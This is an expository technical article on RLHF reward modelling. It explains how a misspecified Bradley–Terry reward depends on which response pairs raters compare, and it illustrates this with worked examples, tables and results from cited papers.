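# How the choice of compared responses changes a misspecified Bradley–Terry reward

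## Reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models to produce responses that people like. Given a prompt, a language model samples a response from a probability distribution called its policy, π. People cannot judge every response the model might produce, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

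*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then show raters two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to the choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the policy's average reward, while a penalty keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model. Raters compare responses because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other, which the rater chose, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The record shows which response the rater preferred but doesn't include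 the numerical reward that the reinforcement-learning step requires.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to get one is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response i a score r_i and sets

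P(a rater prefers i to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any score difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, 3 gives 0.95 and 6 gives 0.998. Equivalently, the score difference equals the log-odds of the choice, log(P/(1 − P)). The log-odds of A over C must therefore equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. This is a strong restriction, because ten responses form 45 pairs and the model has only nine free numbers to fit all 45 probabilities.

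Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what the Bradley–Terry formula assumes about raters. Each response has one fixed utility, shared by all raters. Each rater perceives that utility with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. Across raters, the difference between the biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every pair. The model therefore treats disagreement among raters as noise around a shared utility. The older Thurstone model instead assumes that the biases are normally distributed.

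Fitting the scores is a matter of maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood of a set of scores is the sum, over all recorded choices, of log σ(r_winner − r_loser), and the best scores make this sum as large as possible. As comparisons accumulate without limit, the average per comparison depends on two tables. One is the preference matrix P, whose entry P_ij is the true probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers i to j. The other is the comparison distribution, whose entry w_ij is the share of all comparisons that falls on the pair i and j. With the sign reversed, so that smaller is better, the average is the Bradley–Terry loss:

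L(r) = −Σ w_ij [P_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + P_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)],

with each pair counted once. The scores that minimise L are the learned reward. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when σ(r_i − r_j) equals P_ij exactly. If some set of scores matches every entry of P, that set minimises every term of the sum at once, and the weights w_ij drop out of the answer. If no set does, the terms pull against each other and the weights stay in.

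In a language-model system, a neural network computes each score from the prompt and the response. Liu and colleagues give the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features and fitting it reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

### What comparisons leave open

The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level, and statisticians set it by convention. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, require the scores to sum to zero. In RLHF, where raters compare responses to the same prompt, the overall level can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 2 on one question and 5 on another does not by itself mean the second answer is better.

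Pairwise comparisons do not always determine the differences between scores. Comparisons form a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that raters have compared. Bong and Rinaldo note that if this graph falls into separate pieces, more comparisons of the same pairs cannot determine the ranking between responses in different pieces. For example, if raters compare only A with B and C with D, the scores of C and D can rise together by any amount without changing the likelihood.

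The comparison graph must be connected for the data to determine finite scores, but with finite data this is not enough. If a response has won all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps increasing as its score rises, so there is no finite maximum. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the exact condition is that, for every split of the responses into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. With unlimited data, a connected graph is enough as long as no compared pair has a choice probability of exactly 0 or 1.

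A reward-model dataset typically compares each response once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the chatbot arenas that rank whole language models by public vote, where 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. If every response in a reward-model dataset had its own free score, the graph would consist of isolated pairs, and the data could not determine how responses in different pairs compare. The network connects the pairs because it computes scores from features, so fitting a choice between two responses also changes the scores of similar responses. Where direct comparisons are missing, the fitted reward depends on that similarity.

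### From scores to a policy

The last step of the pipeline maximises average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref), multiplied by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker leash. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

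π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the total one. This is the KL-regularised policy, π proportional to π_ref·exp(βr). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through a case with two options. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 1.0 and −0.5, and β is 2. The new probabilities come out at 0.968 and 0.032. Reading the rewards back off the two policies returns 0.239 and −1.261: the levels have shifted and the gap of 1.5 has survived.

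The unknown constant in the scores therefore does not affect the policy, because it cancels in Z. The gaps between scores do affect it, since each extra unit of score difference multiplies the odds between two responses by e^β. Two rewards with the same ranking but different gaps therefore produce different policies. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, which is enough for picking the single highest-scoring response but not for the formula above.

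Practical training algorithms reach this policy only approximately, and some use the formula in other ways. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) replaces π_ref with the previous round's policy. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, solves the formula for r and fits the policy to the choices without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that it still assumes one score per response and the Bradley–Terry link, so errors in those assumptions affect it too.

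### When no scores fit

A Bradley–Terry reward model is misspecified when no reward in its class reproduces the true preference probabilities. Either no scores can reproduce them, or such scores exist but the reward class is too small to contain them, as when the reward is linear in a few features and the preference is not.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider reward models that score responses using a set of features. They split the loss in excess of the best achievable exactly into two parts. The "embedding loss" arises when the features merge responses that raters treat differently, and the "agreement cost" is the mismatch between the probabilities that remain after merging and those that the scores imply. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. If the features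 cannot distinguish the first response from the third, the model must give the first a 1/2 probability of beating the third, when the true probability is 1/3. If the features distinguish all three, scores still cannot reproduce the probabilities, because scores make the log-odds around the cycle sum to zero and the true log-odds sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08.

When every pair has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, that sum is a complete test of whether Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the probabilities. If it is zero for every triple, we can assign one response a score of 0 and each other response its log-odds against that one, and these scores also give the correct probabilities for all remaining pairs.

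A circle is an extreme case, and the test can fail without one. Suppose half the raters score three responses A, B and C as 3, 0 and −3, and the other half are indifferent among them. Each rater obeys the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Nobody prefers C to A or B to A, so no quarrel about the order exists. The people in the first half choose A over B with probability 0.953, B over C likewise, and A over C with probability 0.998. Those in the second half toss a coin. A comparison given to a randomly drawn rater therefore has these probabilities:

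| Pair | Half with scores 3, 0, −3 | Indifferent half | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| B over C | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| A over C | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.09 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rows imply log-odds of 1.95 for A over C, or a probability of 0.88. The true probability is just under 0.75. The keen raters already choose A over B almost every time, so doubling the gap hardly changes their choices, and the indifferent half keeps the pooled probability below 0.75 however large the gap is. Averaging the two groups' scores also gives the wrong probabilities. The averages for A, B and C are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, which imply 0.82 for A over B and 0.95 for A over C.

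Pooling of this kind is common. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the responses but not who chose between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, a term that covers more than differences between people. For example, a widely used dataset from Anthropic mixes comparisons that raters made for helpfulness with comparisons they made for harmlessness. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalises pooling by assuming that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model and that the probability in the data is the average over annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that Bradley–Terry reward models trained on aggregated labels favour one response about as decisively where annotators diverged as where they agreed.

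An individual rater's choices can also violate the Bradley–Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists intransitive choice, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. Choices can also depend on which other responses are shown. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that some preference data consist of rankings of more than two responses. If showing C changes how often people rank A above B, then P_ij depends on what else the rater saw, and a score that depends only on the response cannot represent this.

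### What the choice of pairs does

Suppose first that the model is right and that all raters share the scores 3, 0 and −3 for responses A, B and C. A developer who wants to know the gap between A and C can have raters compare the two directly, or compare each with B and add the results. With unlimited data both routes give 6, so the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the estimate. Bong and Rinaldo use the Fisher information, whose inverse gives the variance of the estimates in large samples. A comparison at score difference d contributes information in proportion to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 for an even match, 0.045 at a difference of 3 and 0.0025 at a difference of 6, where the outcome is nearly certain. By this approximation, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,600 direct comparisons, or about 350 split equally between A–B and B–C.

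With the pooled raters, the estimated reward gap between A and C is 1.09 from direct comparisons and 1.95 from comparisons through B. More data makes each estimate more precise but doesn't remove the discrepancy. The table below shows the learned reward when raters compare only two of the three pairs. Two pairs are enough to connect the comparison graph, and the model's two free parameters fit the two probabilities exactly, so the misspecification can't be detected from the fit. The last column gives the KL-regularised policy with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy over the three responses.

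| Pairs compared | r_A − r_B | r_B − r_C | r_A − r_C | Policy on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 66%, 25%, 9% |
| A–B and A–C | 0.98 | 0.12 | 1.09 | 58%, 22%, 20% |
| A–C and B–C | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 45%, 40%, 15% |

The raters are the same in every row. When nobody compares B with C, the fit gives B almost the same score as C. It predicts that raters choose B over C 53% of the time, when the true figure is 73%, and the policy produces C about twice as often as in the first row. When raters compare all three pairs, no scores match all three probabilities, so the learned reward is a compromise, the KL projection, which weights each pair by its share w_ij of the comparisons. When the model is misspecified, what the fit estimates therefore depends partly on which pairs are compared. Rawat makes the general point that, with pooled data, the single score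 reflects an aggregation rule that the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss together determine.

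## What the fitted reward converges to when the model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry loss on one pair separates into a part that the scores can change and a part that they cannot. Write q_ij = σ(r_i − r_j) for the model's probability that a rater prefers i to j. With unlimited data the average loss on the pair is −P_ij log q_ij − (1 − P_ij) log(1 − q_ij). This equals H(P_ij) + KL(P_ij ‖ q_ij), where

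H(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P),

KL(P ‖ q) = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

H is the entropy of the choice. It is largest when raters split evenly, and it does not involve the scores. The KL term is the divergence between two coin tosses, one with the raters' probability and one with the model's. It is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive when they differ. Adding up the pairs, each with its share w_ij of the comparisons, gives

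L(r) = Σ w_ij H(P_ij) + Σ w_ij KL(P_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)).

Only the second sum contains r. The learned reward is therefore the one whose choice probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones, weighted by the comparison distribution. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this decomposition with an average over prompts as well as pairs. Their theorem weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, whichever response won.

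This result is a case of a general one in statistics. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum likelihood with a wrong model still converges to a well-defined limit as data accumulate. Lecture notes from Stanford University explain that this limit minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, because the expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus that divergence.

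The KL divergence penalizes the same error in probability more when the true probability is near 0 or 1. A model that predicts 0.55 where the truth is 0.50 incurs a divergence of 0.005, while one that predicts 0.95 where the truth is 0.90 incurs 0.021. But a given change in the score gap moves a probability near 0 or 1 less than one near 1/2. The two effects cancel exactly, so a pair affects the scores in proportion to its share of the comparisons times the error in its probability, however lopsided the pair is.

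Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence on synthetic data. They generated choice probabilities from a known reward r*, then altered the probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them while r* remained the KL projection. They trained small neural networks on 128 to 131,072 comparisons from each version. As the data grew, the root-mean-square distance between the learned reward and r* fell similarly for both versions, from 0.24 to 0.10 with the original probabilities and from 0.25 to 0.07 with the altered ones. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 with the original probabilities, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with the altered ones, because part of that error is the distance between the raters and their projection. The experiment used 16 responses and a target that the researchers had built in, so it confirms the mathematics but does not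 measure how far real reward models are from their raters.

### The first-order condition

The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so the derivative of a pair's loss with respect to r_i is q_ij − P_ij. At the minimum these derivatives, weighted by their shares, must add up to zero for every response:

Σ_j w_ij (P_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)) = 0 for every i.

The misfit on a pair is P_ij − σ(r_i − r_j). The condition requires each response's misfits to cancel across its opponents, so the fitted model correctly predicts how many comparisons each response wins in total, but it can be wrong about the response's win rate against every individual opponent. The condition also determines the learned reward uniquely, up to a constant added to all scores, when the comparison graph is connected. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the loss is convex, and on a connected graph it curves upwards in every direction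 except the one that adds a constant to all scores.

The following example illustrates the condition, and the rest of the text uses it too. Three responses answer the same prompt. A is blunt, B is courteous, and C is a flawed version of B. A randomly drawn rater prefers A to B with probability 0.55, A to C with probability 0.55, and B to C with probability 0.90. Raters need not be confused to produce these probabilities. Suppose 55% of raters care most about directness and rank A top, while the other 45% care most about courtesy and rank A bottom. In both groups, nearly all raters notice the flaw and rank B above C. A is then the Condorcet winner, since a majority prefers it to each other response.

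Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce these probabilities. The log-odds of A over B are 0.20 and those of B over C are 2.20, so the log-odds of A over C would have to be 2.40, but they are 0.20.

When raters compare all three pairs equally often, the learned rewards, with C set to 0, are 0.80 for A and 1.16 for B. The fitted probabilities are these:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability | Misfit |
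|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.41 | +0.14 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.76 | +0.14 |

For A, the misfits of +0.14 and −0.14 cancel, as the condition requires. B's misfits also cancel, at −0.14 against A and +0.14 against C. B gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 59% of raters choose B over A, although 55% choose A.

With three responses, each response takes part in two comparisons, so the condition makes the product of share and misfit the same size on all three pairs. The size of a pair's misfit is therefore inversely proportional to its share, which is why equal shares gave three misfits of the same size. If raters compare A with B 25 times as often as they compare either with C, the misfit on A–B will be 1/25 as large as on each of the other two pairs. No fitted reward can remove the inconsistency in the raters' probabilities, and most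 of it ends up as misfit on the pairs they compared least.

Collecting more data does not reveal the problem. With 10,000 comparisons spread equally over the three pairs, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.03, so B's lead of 0.36 is about twelve standard errors from zero. This standard error already allows for misspecification. The usual formula, the inverse Fisher information, assumes that the model is right, and White showed that the standard tests are invalid when it is not, but the correction is small in this example. The confidence interval is narrow and nearly correct for the KL projection under equal shares, which is a different quantity from the raters' preference between A and B.

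### Independent draws and win rates

In practice nobody sets the shares w_ij pair by pair. A developer usually samples two responses and asks a rater to choose, so the sampling policy μ fixes the shares. If both responses are independent draws from μ, the pair i and j turns up with probability 2μ_iμ_j. Pairs in which the same response appears twice contribute nothing, because the true and fitted probabilities are both 1/2. Dividing the first-order condition for response i by 2μ_i and adding the empty term for i against itself gives

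Σ_j μ_j P_ij = Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is the win rate of i against μ, the probability that a rater prefers i to a random draw from μ. Write it W_i. The right side is a function G evaluated at r_i, where

G(t) = Σ_j μ_j σ(t − r_j).

G does not depend on i, and it rises strictly with t. Since W_i = G(r_i) for every response, a response has a higher learned reward exactly when it has a higher win rate against μ. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) states W_i = G(r_i) as a proposition, which says that for every response μ can produce, the win rate against μ predicted by the fitted model equals the win rate from the raters' choices.

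The preference matrix thus affects the learned reward only through the win rates. A population whose true probabilities were the fitted values above (0.41, 0.69 and 0.76) would fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and produce the same reward under uniform μ. In that population, a majority would prefer B to A.

The best-known form of the result is for uniform μ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting Bradley–Terry to uniformly sampled pairs ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the other alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every candidate ranked below it. In the example, A averages 1.10 points per rater, B 1.35 and C 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that RLHF combines disagreeing raters' choices into a single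 reward as a Borda election would, whatever hidden context separates the raters. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the theorem without regularisation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues include a penalty (λ/2) Σ r_i², which guarantees that a minimum exists. With uniform μ, the penalty leaves the ranking unchanged because it adds the same increasing function of r_i to G for every response. With unequal μ, the added term is λr_i/(2μ_i), which pulls the score of a rare response towards zero more strongly than that of a common one. Two responses with nearly equal win rates can therefore swap places in the ranking.

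Uniform sampling is also a poor description of language models. A model produces some responses thousands of times as often as others, and there is no list of responses, fixed in advance, to sample uniformly from. The version with general μ is therefore the relevant one for reward models.

### The order of A and B depends on the share of C

The win-rate result gives the order of A and B without any fitting. When the opponent is A or B, A's win probability exceeds B's by 0.05 (0.50 against 0.45 when the opponent is A, 0.55 against 0.50 when it is B). When the opponent is C, B's exceeds A's by 0.35. So A has the higher win rate when

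0.05 (1 − μ_C) > 0.35 μ_C,

which means μ_C < 1/8. How μ divides the remaining share between A and B makes no difference to the order. The table gives the learned reward for four sampling policies, with C's reward set to 0. The last column shows how often the KL-regularised policy produces A and B when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

| Shares of A, B, C in μ | Win rates of A, B | Rewards of A, B | Policy on A, B |
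|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.545, 0.815 | 0.38, 1.78 | 17%, 71% |
| one third each | 0.533, 0.617 | 0.80, 1.16 | 35%, 50% |
| 43.75%, 43.75%, 12.5% | 0.528, 0.528 | 0.97, 0.97 | 42%, 42% |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.526, 0.484 | 1.06, 0.89 | 46%, 39% |

The raters are the same in every row. A's win rate hardly changes, because 55% of raters prefer A to either opponent. B's win rate depends heavily on how often it is compared with C, its flawed copy. When μ often produces C, B wins many easy comparisons, and the fit can represent these wins only by raising B's score, which also raises B relative to A.

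A larger β magnifies the difference. With β = 10, the rewards in the second row make B about 37 times as likely as A, while those in the last row make A about five times as likely as B.

Making C rare brings the fitted comparison of A with B close to the truth, but it worsens the fit for C. In the last row, the model predicts that raters choose B over C 71% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, and A over C 74% of the time, when it is 55%. Only 4% of the comparisons involve C, so these errors add little to the loss.

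### When the two draws differ

The step that fails without independent and identical draws is the claim that G is the same for every response. The first-order condition still holds, but each response now has its own mix of opponents. Let v_i(j) be the share of i's comparisons in which the opponent is j. Then

Σ_j v_i(j) P_ij = Σ_j v_i(j) σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is i's win rate against the responses it was compared with, and the function on the right differs between responses. So a response compared with weak ones can have a high win rate but a low score.

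Suppose raters compare only A with B and B with C, equally often. B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, yet the learned rewards are 2.40 for A, 2.20 for B and 0 for C. B has the higher win rate because half of its comparisons are with C, which it usually beats, while A is compared only with B and wins more often than not. If raters instead compare A with C and B with C, the rewards are 0.20, 2.20 and 0. These two designs give the extreme values of A's reward minus B's. When responses are drawn independently from μ, this difference approaches +0.20 as C's share of μ shrinks to zero and −2.00 as C's share grows to one.

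Small departures from independent draws also change the result. Suppose a developer avoids identical pairs by redrawing the second response until it differs from the first. The pairs' shares are then no longer proportional to μ_iμ_j, because redrawing favours pairs that contain a common response. If A and B are equally common, they now tie when C makes up 14.6% of μ, instead of 12.5%. Discarding the whole pair and drawing both responses again would keep the threshold at 12.5%, because it doesn't change the relative shares of the remaining pairs.

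A more common departure is to draw one response from μ and the other from a different source ν. The share of pair (i, j) is then proportional to μ_iν_j + μ_jν_i. A response that only μ produces is compared only with responses from ν, and vice versa. The fit therefore scores the two sets using different comparisons but puts the scores on one scale. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, this would do no harm, because the scores would account for the difference in comparisons.

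### Proofs that the reward depends on the sampling policy

The example shows this dependence for one preference matrix, and Munos and colleagues prove it for all misspecified ones. In their Theorem 2, r^π is the best Bradley–Terry reward when both responses come from a policy π. If the fitted probabilities differ from the true ones on some pair y and y′, there is another policy π′ with the same support that leads to a different reward.

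The proof constructs π′ from π by halving the probability of every response except y′ and giving the freed probability to y′. For any table of preferences, the win rate of y against π′ is then half its win rate against π plus a positive multiple of its probability of beating y′. The raters' table and the fitted model's table give y the same win rate against π, by the proposition on win rates, but different probabilities of beating y′, so they give y different win rates against π′. The reward fitted under π′ must match the raters' win rate against π′. The reward fitted under π does not, so the two rewards differ.

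If π is uniform in the running example, with y = A and y′ = C, then halving the shares of A and B leaves C with two thirds of π′. The raters prefer A to a draw from π′ with probability 0.542. The scores fitted under uniform sampling give 0.611, so they cannot minimise the new loss. Refitting lowers A's reward from 0.80 to 0.50 and raises B's from 1.16 to 1.56.

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, use the same approach with a more general change of policy. They multiply the probability of every response except y′ by 1 − δ, for any δ between 0 and 1, and give the remaining probability to y′. Munos and colleagues' construction is the case δ = 1/2. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, the reward changes even when the policy moves only slightly.

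Both papers claim that the score gap between y and y′ changes, but their proofs show only that the gap between y and some response changes, and that response need not be y′. This is still enough to conclude that the reward depends on the sampling policy.

Nath and colleagues also give a three-response example. It starts from a table of preference probabilities that Bradley–Terry fits exactly, with scores of 0 for y₁, log 9 = 2.20 for y₂ and log 2 = 0.69 for y₃. They then change the probability that raters choose y₂ over y₃ from 9/11 to 1/2. No scores fit the new table, because y₂ and y₃ would need equal scores, but raters prefer y₂ to y₁ more often than they prefer y₃ to y₁. If most comparisons are between y₁ and y₂, the score of y₃ depends on how its few comparisons are split between the two. It is 0.69 if raters compare y₃ only with y₁, 2.20 if only with y₂, and 1.55 if equally often with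 each. Nath and colleagues suggest that the model may get y₁ and y₂ right and mis-score only y₃, leaving it at 0.69, but this requires that raters never compare y₃ with y₂.

They connect the example to real data by reporting that about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, have equal scores. That figure does not measure misspecification, because the Bradley–Terry model can exactly fit a single pair on which raters are indifferent by giving both responses the same reward. Misspecification arises only when the two responses win at different rates against a third.

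### How far one more comparison moves the reward

The theorems establish that the reward changes without giving the amount. A formula for small changes follows from the first-order condition. Suppose the developer replaces a small fraction ε of all comparisons with comparisons of one pair, k and l. At the old scores the existing comparisons are in balance and contribute no gradient, so the only force on the scores comes from the new pair and is proportional to its misfit. The scores then shift until the curvature of the loss cancels that force:

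dr/dε = H⁻¹ (e_k − e_l) (P_kl − σ(r_k − r_l)).

Here e_k is the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

H = Σ w_ij σ(r_i − r_j)(1 − σ(r_i − r_j)) (e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ.

Adding a constant to all scores leaves the loss unchanged, so H has no ordinary inverse, and H⁻¹ means the inverse among scores that sum to zero. The shift is large when the misfit on the added pair is large, or when the existing comparisons determine the scores only weakly, because H is then small in some direction.

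The gap between k and l moves towards the raters' true log-odds whenever the misfit is not zero, because H⁻¹ is positive in the direction e_k − e_l. The formula therefore proves, for changes in the shares of pairs, the sharper claim that Munos and colleagues and Nath and colleagues make for changes of policy.

In the running example, B leads A by 0.36 when the three pairs have equal shares of the comparisons. Moving one percentage point of all comparisons to A–B reduces the lead by 0.012, while moving it to A–C increases the lead by 0.006 and moving it to B–C increases it by 0.007. Adding B–C comparisons increases B's lead even though they involve no judgement about A. Raters choose B over C more often than the model predicts, so the extra comparisons raise B's reward more than A's. The formula is only approximate for larger changes. It predicts that moving 10% of comparisons to A–B will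 cut B's lead to 0.24, and refitting gives 0.25. The developer would have to move 45% to bring A level with B, whereas a straight-line extrapolation gives 29%.

Changing the sampling policy μ changes how often many pairs are compared. Raising the share of one response k pushes the reward of every other response i up or down in proportion to μ_i times the misfit of i against k. Responses that beat k more often than the model predicts gain reward. When μ produces more of C, B gains because its true probability of beating C is 0.90 and the fitted one is 0.76, while A loses because its true probability is 0.55 and the fitted one is 0.69. If training makes the policy produce less of C, B loses and A gains, so the learned reward can shift between rounds of RLHF.

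### When the choice of pairs stops mattering

If the true probabilities are exactly Bradley–Terry and the reward class contains the true scores, as it does when the scores are free, every misfit in the formula is zero. Changing the shares then doesn't change the fitted scores, as long as the comparison graph stays connected.

Some data satisfy the Bradley–Terry model by construction. Pukdee and colleagues consider datasets in which the chosen response comes from one distribution p₊ and the rejected response, independently, from another distribution p₋. A developer produces such data by labelling every output of a strong model as better than every output of a weak one. For a pair i and j, the odds that i is the chosen response are p₊(i)p₋(j) to p₊(j)p₋(i), so the score log(p₊(i)/p₋(i)) fits exactly. The model is correctly specified, but the reward depends only on the two generators. If the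 strong model produces C 10% of the time and the weak model 40%, C's score is log(1/4) = −1.39, regardless of what raters think of it. Replacing a generator therefore changes the preference probabilities as well as how often each pair appears. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the construction fails when the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two responses are no longer independent.

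A misspecified fit can also be unaffected by how comparisons are divided among the compared pairs when the comparison graph has no loops, because the scores then match every compared pair exactly, as they did when raters compared only two of the three pairs. The reward still depends on which pairs are compared.

A weaker condition is enough to keep the ranking the same under every μ. When the compared responses are drawn independently, response i always ranks above j if i does better than j against every possible opponent, including i and j themselves. If i does better against some opponents and j against others, some sampling policies rank i above j and others rank j above i. In the running example, the win probabilities against A, B and C are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.55 for A, and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.90 for B. A does better against A and B, but B does better against C, so their order depends on μ.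 C never does better than A or B against any opponent, so it comes last under every μ that produces all three responses. With the pooled raters of the previous section, half of them keen and half indifferent, one response in each pair does better against every opponent. The sampling policy then changes the gaps between rewards but not their order, which would be harmless if the policy trained on the reward depended only on the order.

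Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, proved that both a version of the Borda count and Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood converge to an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition strictly weaker than the Bradley–Terry model. The Borda theorem helps explain this result. With equal shares, the fit ranks by Borda count, so it recovers the majority order whenever the Borda order agrees with it, even if no scores reproduce the probabilities. In the running example, the two orders disagree.

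One can also remove the dependence by defining the target without using each pair's share of the comparisons. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards of language models. The method first estimates the preference probabilities for each pair, using any machine-learning method, and then computes the scores from them by a fixed formula. One such formula finds the scores that best fit the log-odds of all pairs by least squares, counting each pair once. In the running example, this gives 0.93 for A, 1.46 for B and 0 for C, however often raters compared each pair. The method requires that every pair has some chance of being labelled, and that which pairs get labels does not depend on the outcomes once the prompt is known. The first requirement is realistic for a few dozen language models but much harder to meet for the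 responses to a prompt, most of which no rater will ever see.

The formula also contains a comparison distribution, because counting each pair once weights all pairs equally. This puts B ahead for the same reason that uniform sampling does. Munos and colleagues avoid scores by training a model that takes both responses as input and estimates P_ij directly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its estimate for a pair does not depend on how often raters compared that pair, but someone must still decide how to use the estimates to choose between A and B.

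## Reward models too simple for the preferences they fit

In the running example, the raters caused the misfit. But even when every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the choice of pairs changes the learned reward if the reward class is too small to contain the true reward.

Suppose the responses to a prompt differ only in length, which is 1, 2 or 3. All raters share the true rewards 3, 4 and 3 for these lengths, so they like the medium response best and the other two equally. The developer fits a reward that is linear in length, r(ℓ) = sℓ, whose only parameter is the slope s.

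Raters choose length 2 over length 1 with probability σ(1) = 0.731. If the data contain only such pairs, the fitted slope is +1. Raters choose length 3 over length 2 with probability σ(−1) = 0.269, so pairs of lengths 2 and 3 alone give a slope of −1. Both datasets fit the model perfectly, and the two learned rewards rank the responses in opposite orders. If a share w of the comparisons is of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the model must predict the same probability σ(s) that the longer response wins in every comparison. The loss is smallest when this prediction equals the average:

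σ(s) = 0.731w + 0.269(1 − w).

The slope is 0.78 when w is 0.9, zero when w is 0.5 and −0.78 when w is 0.1. Adding a squared term to the model removes this dependence on w, since 4ℓ − ℓ² equals 3, 4 and 3 at the three lengths. The fit then recovers the true reward for any mixture that contains both kinds of pair.

The previous section's win-rate result also fails here, because it needs one first-order condition per response and the linear model has only one parameter, which gives only one condition. Under that condition, the misfits, each multiplied by the difference in length, sum to zero across comparisons. If all three lengths are equally common and raters compare all three pairs, length 2 has a win rate of 0.65 against a random draw and the others have 0.42, yet the fitted slope is zero, so all three get the same score.

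Suppose the sampling policy now produces lengths 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and we discard pairs of equal length. Two thirds of the remaining pairs compare a response of length 1 with one of length 2, and the fitted slope is 0.31. The table shows the KL-regularised policy trained on this reward, with the sampling policy as the reference.

| β | Policy on lengths 1, 2, 3 | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
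|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.47 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 40%, 37%, 23% | 0.58 | 3.37 |
| 10 | 1%, 11%, 88% | 0.90 | 3.11 |

The learned reward keeps rising with β, while the true reward peaks at 3.38 when β is about 2.8 and then falls. On pairs from the sampling policy, the learned reward matches the rater's choice 63% of the time, and the true reward would match it only 68% of the time. On pairs from the policy in the last row, the learned reward's match rate drops to 29%.

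### Covariate shift

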